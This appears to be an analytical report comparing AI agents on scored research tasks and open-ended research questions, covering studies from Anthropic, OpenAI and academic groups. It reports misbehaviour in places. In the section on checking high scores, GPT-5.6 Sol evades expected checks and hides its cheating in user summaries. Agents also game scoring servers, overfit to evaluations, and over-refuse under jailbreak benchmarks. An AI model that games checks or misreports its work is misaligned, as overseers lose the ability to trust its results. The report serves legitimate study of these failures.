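The tests in the training studies all came with a metric, so they can't show how well an agent performs when it has to decide what counts as success. In 2026, several groups gave agents whole research projects, some with a score to raise and others with only a question to answer. Agents given a score raised it more than experienced researchers did, while agents given only a question wrote papers that experts rejected. But the projects also differed in other ways, such as their length and the standard required, which could explain some of the gap.

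### How high the scores have gone

By June 2026, the top medal rate on MLE-bench listed by Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, was 50.67%, up from 16.9% at the benchmark's launch. That works out to medals in 38 of the 75 contests: 15 of the 22 easiest, 17 of the 38 of medium difficulty and 6 of the 15 hardest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models it released in July, introduces a revised version of the test with 72 contests. OpenAI dropped contests that agents had mastered or that revealed little, and added new ones from 2025 and 2026. An agent can now check its score on the test set up to three times. OpenAI then ranks the agent's entry against strong solutions from a system that uses extra computing power, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old medal rates.

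In PostTrainBench, the agent gets a model that has had little training beyond pretraining and has to improve the model's score on a particular test. In OpenAI's shortened version, the agent has one GPU for five hours and chooses the training data and method. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the July models, did better than GPT-5.5 but often relied on a narrow set of strategies. When the models reasoned for longer, they sometimes fitted their work too closely to the evaluation, which lowered their scores.

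The largest gains have come from making code run faster, as in Claude's roughly 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test. Anthropic calls performance on this part of research superhuman. That seems fair, since a skilled person reaches only a fourfold speed-up in a day's work, though someone with a month might get much further. The speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was. In a similar test at OpenAI, the best human solution cuts training time by 72%, making it only about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code.

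High scores also need checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports that the model sometimes took steps to avoid the checks it expected, and often played down or left out its cheating in its summaries for the user.

### Nine agents with one number to raise

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more ambitious project from April. The researchers were interested in how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this problem, they had a small, weak model teach a larger one, and looked for training methods that would let the larger model outperform its teacher. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

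gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the student to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The copies proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a server that scored their ideas.

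The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. But the agents' work cost only about $18,000, including computing, so a lab could easily afford the extra hours.

The methods worked less well outside the chat tasks on which the agents had developed them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that the methods can't work at that scale. Anthropic still concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

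Some agents also exploited the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code against some tests and used the results instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic presents the project as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. It was open-ended in that nobody told the agents which methods to try, but a numerical score determined whether they succeeded, so it was a large scored task under this report's definitions. Anthropic was more careful in April, when it wrote that it had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation because the problem had a single objective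 measure of success.

The people running the experiment also guided the search slightly by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that look inside a model. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. Prescribing a sequence of steps made the results much worse.

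### Fixes for ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), gave agents a broader set of problems. The agents had to retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection).

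For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and started again.

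The score combined three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect one, as a percentage of that distance. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages. If a method closed 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to succeed.

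The agents found a fix for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic also says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' other capabilities, which slightly overstates the results. Chen and colleagues report that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. They rejected a method only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, because the test was too small to distinguish smaller drops from chance.

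### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The participants had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favored the agents because they could see a score, revise and try again, while the people submitted their ideas without testing them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other capabilities, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small adjustment. Luck also inflates the agents' result, since it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

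The agents' lead looks larger in averages than in a comparison of the best methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance on average, compared with 20% for six human researchers, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the study as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

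Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs with a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For one failure, the researchers also gave five agents five different human ideas. This made the early attempts more varied, but the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts, and the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

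This suggests that agents with a score to raise don't need a person to point them towards a method. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't show human ideas are useless, because every agent had read a survey of human research. Of the agents' methods for addressing models' tendency to give in to users' beliefs, 98% used the same published technique. Nobody tested what would happen if people didn't choose the benchmarks.

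### What happens with the wrong benchmark

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with one benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

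They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average.

A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. The researchers anticipated this and rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the distance on average, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. Judging agents by that benchmark alone would have rewarded them for producing models that refuse too much to be useful.

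In these experiments, the agents raised the number they were told to raise. Whether that achieved anything useful depended on the people who chose the benchmarks, combined them, and ruled out unhelpful ways of scoring well.

The production result was better than in April. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the result had a limitation similar to April's. The score came from the same type of automated audit that had guided the search, so it's harder to tell how far the improvement would carry over to other tests.

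### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do without a metric. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The agent wrote its own paper on each question, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

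One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when the model's accuracy falls on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and not go off for harmless changes in the data.

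Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate GPU credits. It could use the web, assign work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did essentially all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The team had to fix one bug in OpenClaw. It also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer rewrites of the finished papers. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

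Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1. The graders liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the graders' own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting. But David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could work.

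### Where the two projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes from the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, rejected the hypotheses when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later did. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. The reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

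A third weakness was that they didn't go back and start again. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them on a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build was impossible. (The instructions required a paper and gave it no way to report that it had no good result, which may have encouraged this.)

The agents also managed time and money poorly. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

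Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The personality agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

A metric would have helped most with the first three failures. In a Kaggle contest, the leaderboard gives an agent a good idea of whether its model is good enough and whether to abandon an approach. But forgetting a page limit or wasting a budget could ruin a long project even if it had a score.

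### How much can two papers show?

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This is some evidence that a better model or scaffold would not have been enough to succeed. The new agent did find a real dataset to test its ideas on, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly or write it up.

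The sample is tiny, with only two questions and five runs, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the project, add in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they were already well known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have influenced the design.

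These are real weaknesses, but they probably don't explain the scores. The AI reviewers had no competing paper and raised many of the same objections. The team also reported that the agents succeeded at engineering, which most of its collaborators hadn't expected. This is some evidence that the team wasn't only looking for failure.

A bigger gap in the evaluation is that no human researchers attempted the same questions in six days. The original research took months, so a good researcher with the same deadline might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The agents fell short of a high standard, but the evaluation doesn't show how they compare with a person given the same time.

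### Projects with part of the answer supplied

Some tests leave more for the agent to work out than a Kaggle contest does, but they still have a known answer or a final score.

OpenAI used to test its models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of questions based on problems that had held up its own research. It dropped the test in July 2026 after finding that some of the problems weren't solvable under the test conditions. A low score could therefore reflect broken questions as well as a weak model, so comparing a model's score on this test with its score on MLE-bench isn't a reliable way to measure how well contest skill carries over to a lab's hardest problems. OpenAI kept the replacement tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

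One alternative to Kaggle-style tasks is to have agents diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The grader has the answers, but the agent has to find each cause itself. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was meaningfully better at this than earlier models but still solved only some of the bugs.

Anthropic reports that in its engineers' everyday sessions with Claude, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the problem to an obscure setting, work that would normally take two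 or three days.

That is impressive, and much closer to the job than a Kaggle contest. But another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and an engineer is there to redirect the work. Success was also easy to recognize in the crash example, because the jobs would stop crashing. OpenAI is more modest, describing its own system as a research intern.

### Inventing a method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent machine learning methods that work in more than one setting. The full benchmark has 140 tasks, and MLExpert's research tasks came from a shorter version. In each task, the agent gets the code for at least three strong human methods and tries to improve on them. The benchmark also limits the size of the model so that an agent can't raise its score by making the model bigger.

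On the benchmark's scale, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50 on each measure. The best human methods average 42.6 overall rather than 50 because different methods win on different measures. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five agents on the full benchmark, scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests. It beat the human methods in two of the 12 research areas, robotics and optimisation.

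A score of 36 is respectable for an agent with three tests, since it competed against the best methods the field had produced over years. Experts who read the entries were less impressed, finding that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at tuning than at inventing, but their evidence is good only for weaker models. When they told agents to improve an existing method instead of inventing one, the weaker models' scores rose, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

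In a smaller experiment on five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues gave agents more control over their research. An agent normally had three full-size runs, but here it could spend the compute for two of them however it liked, for example on many short tests with smaller models. Hugging Face used its ablations this way, and an agent that planned well should have benefited. GPT-5.4 improved, but the other four agents did worse.

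The metric and the research problems stayed the same in that experiment, so neither can explain the drop. The agents had trouble choosing which experiments to run and deciding what to conclude about the large one from the small ones. The evidence isn't strong, because it covers only five tasks and models from spring 2026, but it suggests that agents still need judgment when they are given a metric.

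### What else could explain the contrast?

Anthropic's August study and the shadow evaluations are the most useful pair to compare, because the main runs in both used the same model.

| | August study | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Reduce a named failure on given benchmarks | Answer a research question |
| Feedback | A score for every method | AI reviews of drafts |
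| Time | Up to 48 hours, with five agents in parallel | Six days |
| Standard | Improve on the untrained model | Write a paper worthy of a top conference |

Model age therefore can't explain why the agents succeeded in one study and failed in the other. But the failure is limited evidence about current agents, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the shadow evaluations and nobody has published a repeat of them with that model.

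Project length is a more plausible explanation, because agents lose track of things over several days. But Chen and colleagues also ran teams of 12 agents for a week on larger models, and those agents reduced all ten failures together. They managed this partly because they started afresh for each new method, with a file of notes and a leaderboard showing what had worked. A score makes it easy to break a long project into short ones. The shadow agents also had notes, but no simple way to record whether one half-finished argument was better than another.

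The scaffolds differed too. Chen and colleagues built theirs for this kind of search, and results got worse when they removed the shared forum or the literature survey in single trial runs. Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose software, and a bug in it forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personality agent five times. They doubt this mattered much, because the two papers had similar faults and the second scaffold didn't rescue the TabPFN project. Still, nobody has put as much effort into a scaffold for open-ended research as into scaffolds for raising a score.

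The difference in standards is probably the most important alternative explanation. Methods in the August study could succeed without being new, and most followed the existing literature closely. Researchers with unpublished papers might have rejected many of these methods if they had graded them as conference submissions. But novelty may not have been the main obstacle. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues found that AI judges rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas.

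A better experiment would keep the question and the standard the same and vary only whether agents are given a metric. The TabPFN question would suit this. Researchers could collect datasets that changed over time, record which changes had reduced the model's accuracy, and score each alarm on how well it distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. One group of agents would get this benchmark and the other only the original question, with the same model, scaffold and budget. If the first group built much better alarms, the missing metric would be the likely reason for the difference. If both groups failed, the problem was probably too hard for the agents even with a metric, and the shadow evaluations would be weaker evidence about framing than they seem.

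## Can framing and taste be measured and trained?

Critics of competition-style training say it leaves out problem framing and research taste. Both are easier to test if we separate the strategic choice of problem, where framing begins, from tactical choices such as which experiment to run next.

A Kaggle host makes the strategic decision, but competitors still have to decide which model to try next, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Those choices require some taste, so the critics' case is strongest for the decisions made before a contest begins.

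### One complaint, two experiments

Suppose customers complain that a lab's model answers questions about short reports well but fails on long documents. "Why does this model fail on long documents?" is a good question, but it needs to be more specific before anyone can test it with an experiment.

One researcher suspects that the model loses track of passages in a long text. She takes short documents with questions that the model already answers correctly, pads them with unrelated text to lengths of up to 200 pages, and places the original passage at the start, middle or end. She measures accuracy at each length and position. If accuracy falls as the padding grows, length itself is causing errors, and the lab might train the model on longer texts.

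Her colleague suspects that questions about long documents are simply harder, because the answers combine facts from several chapters. He collects real questions that the model got wrong, shows it only the passages it needs, and measures the share it now gets right. If most answers are still wrong, longer training texts won't help much, and the lab should teach the model to combine facts.

If he is right, the model might score 95% at every length, because each of her questions depends on a single passage. She could then conclude that there is no problem while customers keep complaining. The lab could even turn her design into a scored task, and an agent could raise the score to 99% without helping those customers.

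Deciding what would settle a question is also harder than it looks. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models design small experiments and set a threshold for each result in advance. In four runs, agents tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three agents set the threshold at 5 percentage points and their experiments passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and its experiment failed, though three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. An environment that rewarded agents for passing their own thresholds would teach them to set easy ones.

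### Would Claude have chosen a better next step?

Anthropic tested models' tactical judgment on real sessions from early 2026, in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had sent the session off course for a while. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

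Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results give a rough idea of how Claude would do over a whole session. Suppose a share *d* of the decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. If the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat the researcher in

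0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of all decisions. That is more than half only if *d* is above 68%, and researchers presumably don't go wrong two thirds of the time. Claude's suggestions could still be useful, since a researcher can ignore the bad ones, but Anthropic identified the detours with hindsight. Someone in the middle of a detour may not know that it is time to listen.

The judging is also a weakness. The judge could see where the researcher's step had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge compared a real result with an imagined one. It may also favor ideas that resemble its own. The 20% figure shows that the judge didn't automatically side with the model, but it could still have a smaller bias. Comparing the models with each other is safer because they all faced the same moments, and by that measure Claude's judgment improved noticeably in five months.

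### Experiments with a fixed goal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses results from real experiments instead of imagined ones. The benchmark has eight secret AI research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also published one task that they didn't use, in which the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Every model gets the same coding agent, so poor coding doesn't hide good taste. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU.

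Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and kept the best human attempt. They then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score.

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. These results make it hard to argue that agents have no research taste.

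The experts were still better at deciding which results to trust. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human competitors first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. An AI labeller found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final entries or in the experts' entries, so the tasks may not have required invention.

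For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that withheld the metric. They told the model only that a hidden score existed, so it had to judge its own progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. The experts had the metric, so the lower figures don't show how well a person would have done without it.

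This is nearly the comparison that the shadow evaluations lacked, and it suggests that agents can still make progress without a metric, but much less efficiently. Both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that held-out data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing good evaluation data is part of framing, so at least that part can be measured.

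### Guessing which idea will work

Researchers with good taste save time by skipping experiments that are likely to fail. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could learn to do this. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two jailbreaking methods, and asked models which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with a literature search tool picked the better idea in 77% of newer pairs.

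This system scored 64.4% on 45 pairs about language models, seven pairs more than a majority vote of five experts, which scored 48.9%. However, each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair, far less than most people would spend before committing months to a project. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of those ideas, so even a modest ability to predict the winners would be useful.

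Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They trained it on idea pairs from public leaderboards, and it reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

These studies show that models can learn part of taste from the results of past experiments. In each study, though, someone had already chosen the goal and the benchmarks. A model could predict perfectly which of two methods would win the padded-document test without detecting that it was the wrong test for the lab to run.

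### Choosing the problem

Strategic taste is much harder to measure because there are no known correct answers to score against. Citations are one substitute. A December 2025 test ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Models compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and every model's resulting ranking matched the citation ranking poorly. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation-based one.

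Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations take years to accumulate and partly measure how famous a paper's authors are. They used researchers' own plans instead. They showed eight models a project's goal and results, then asked them to choose between a next step the project's researchers had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders and picked the recommended step both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. But when ten people answered some of the same questions, seeing each in only one order, they picked the recommended step only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may therefore have good taste even if it disagrees with the project's researchers.

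Experts also disagree with each other. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when only confident judgments made after discussion in pairs were counted. Removing close calls left 92 pairs of proposals, with 77% agreement. On these, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most others were close to guessing. So the models missed distinctions that experts found fairly clear. It is unclear whether they would do worse than an expert on the close calls, since the experts don't agree on those.

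*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals from six models with the papers that whole research communities published in 2026. The models read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The models often found the problems that people went on to study, but they were much worse at finding the concrete approaches. If that is right, the low match supports the critics less than it seems to, because choosing a direction is not the main thing that agents lack.

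A benchmark like this rewards conformity, since a brilliant question that nobody else asked in 2026 would match nothing. To check whether the benchmark was missing such questions, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals with no human counterpart did worst, so most of them were probably weaker ideas.

Kanke's agents had more freedom than the models in these tests, because they could ask any question inspired by a recent paper. AI auditors and novelty judges considered 194 of their 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. That is a good result, but only about 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. The agents also weren't very good at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's favourite of its five experiments was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment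 it wrote first worked about as well. There was no human comparison, and a graduate student with five ideas might choose no better.

### Can outcomes teach taste?

People acquire research intuition by seeing many experiments succeed and fail, and Wen and colleagues think models can do this faster because they can learn from far more results. On this view, contests are a good place to learn because an agent can guess that a change will help, run it and find out within minutes, thousands of times over. Sholto Douglas's optimism about reinforcement learning rests on a similar idea. Anthropic also suggests taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which models once couldn't do and now can.

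TasteVal's results fit this optimistic view. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Jaffe and Sherburn think labs may not even be training directly for experimental taste.

The objection is that an agent can learn from feedback only about choices it makes. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which all share a question, a dataset and a metric, so differences in reward can't come from choosing a better question. Even if the question is worthless, GRPO will make the best answer to it more likely.

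This objection seems right about what contests teach directly, but it doesn't rule out transfer. An agent that has seen many experiments fail may get better at recognising hopeless projects, as a person might. The evidence for transfer is thin. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on research proposals, even though both were among the best models at long practical tasks. Each score was uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the models may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. A better test would be to train a model on contests and measure how well it chooses problems before and after, which nobody seems to have done.

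### What could reward a good question?

Developers could train agents to frame problems by building environments in which the agents choose the question or the metric, but they would need a grader for those choices.

Old papers offer a quick one, because their citations have already arrived. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and trained a judge model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it did equally well on papers from the year after its training data ended. They then used the judge to train a second model that proposes follow-up ideas. For each paper, this model writes a group of *G* ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea earns

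reward = comparisons won / (*G* − 1).

In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven scores about 0.71. Other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those it wrote before training.

Nobody had carried out the ideas, though, so the model had learned to score well with a judge that predicts popularity. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reduced the circularity by comparing new ideas with historical ones whose citations were known, but it still had to estimate the new ideas' impact. An agent trained this way might learn to spot important problems or fashionable ones, and it is hard to tell which from citations.

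Running the experiments would give a more reliable signal. Kanke proposes a test in which an agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and can revise its plan after the first results. This could also be a training environment. Feedback would come quickly, since his experiments were limited to 45 minutes on a GPU. Proposing and running a set of five cost about $15 for an agent working alone. The difficulty is judging which experiments were worth running. His AI auditors tended to favour obvious follow-ups and experiments that had passed their thresholds, so agents rewarded by them would probably become more cautious.

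Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, want benchmarks whose metric is worth improving for its own sake. Theirs measures how fast a program can train a small language model to a given quality, and their system cut the record from 175.2 seconds to 172.7. To prevent cheating, they fixed the data and the formula for the loss, and they accept that this rules out some real innovations. The agent still works on a question chosen for it, though a better one than it would get on Kaggle.

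A more ambitious environment could have an agent write a benchmark and reward it for how much the benchmark helps other agents improve a model. In the long-document example, the agent would receive the customers' complaints and produce a dataset and a metric. Other agents would then improve the model against that metric, and the designer would test the improved model on customers' questions that none of the agents had seen. The padded documents would bring almost no reward, because a model that improved on them would still fail on the customers' questions. Questions that combine facts from several chapters would bring more. TasteVal's tasks without a metric already work a little like this, since the agent has to build its own evaluation and a hidden test measures the quality of its work.

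Feedback would take much longer than in a contest, because judging one benchmark requires a whole search. Anthropic's agents had up to 48 hours to find a fix for each alignment failure. One contest-trained model needed about 25,600 graded attempts. At 48 hours each, that many searches would take 51 days even with a thousand running at once. Shorter searches would reduce the wait. A model that predicts outcomes might also reduce it, and Wen and colleagues suggest using one as a source of reward, but agents could learn to exploit its mistakes.

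Even then, the designer would have chosen the complaint and the hidden test. The agent would practise choosing data and a metric, but not deciding whether the lab should prioritise long documents over, say, invented references. To grade that decision the same way, the lab would have to spend a year on each problem from the same starting point and compare the results, which is impossible because it can't repeat the year.

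## Does AI progress come from routine work or from rare ideas?

Agents' weakness at choosing problems may not matter much if AI advances mainly through small improvements to existing systems. A lab could leave the few strategic decisions to people, give agents everything else, and still move much faster. But data on how engineers spend their working hours doesn't show whether small improvements drive most progress, so that claim needs separate evidence.

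### The case for small steps

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It names a few exceptions, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, but says ideas this big arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. Anthropic concludes that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how soon it gets the results.

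This probably describes an ordinary month in a lab fairly well, and Hugging Face's work on SmolLM3 was similar. But big ideas could be rare and still account for most of the progress, especially if the steps in between mainly get more out of the last big idea.

Anthropic also argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never developed good research taste, because staff who no longer carry out experiments themselves can direct many more of them. This only works if a lab has enough good projects. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. That could mean that ideas aren't scarce, or that the judgment to pick the right ones is scarce.

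Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and their co-authors agree that agents will make rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems faster and cheaper. In AI as Normal Technology, they doubt that improving scores on such tasks will lead to broad self-improvement, partly because researchers often can't identify the next obstacle until they have overcome the last one. For example, it wasn't clear how much good training environments would matter until they proved useful for models that think for longer before answering. An agent trying to raise scores on the benchmarks that were popular a few years earlier would have had no reason to build these environments.

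### Where the efficiency gains came from

Researchers often measure progress in training methods by how much computing they save. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with half the computing, it has a gain of 2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods had made training about 20,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. They credited the transformer with a gain of about 7. Because gains multiply, its share of the total is a ratio of logarithms:

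log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%.

On this estimate, the transformer, the most famous idea in modern AI, accounts for only a fifth of the progress, so small steps could account for much of the rest. Ho and colleagues warned that the transformer's share could be too low if it also made it easier to use more computing power effectively.

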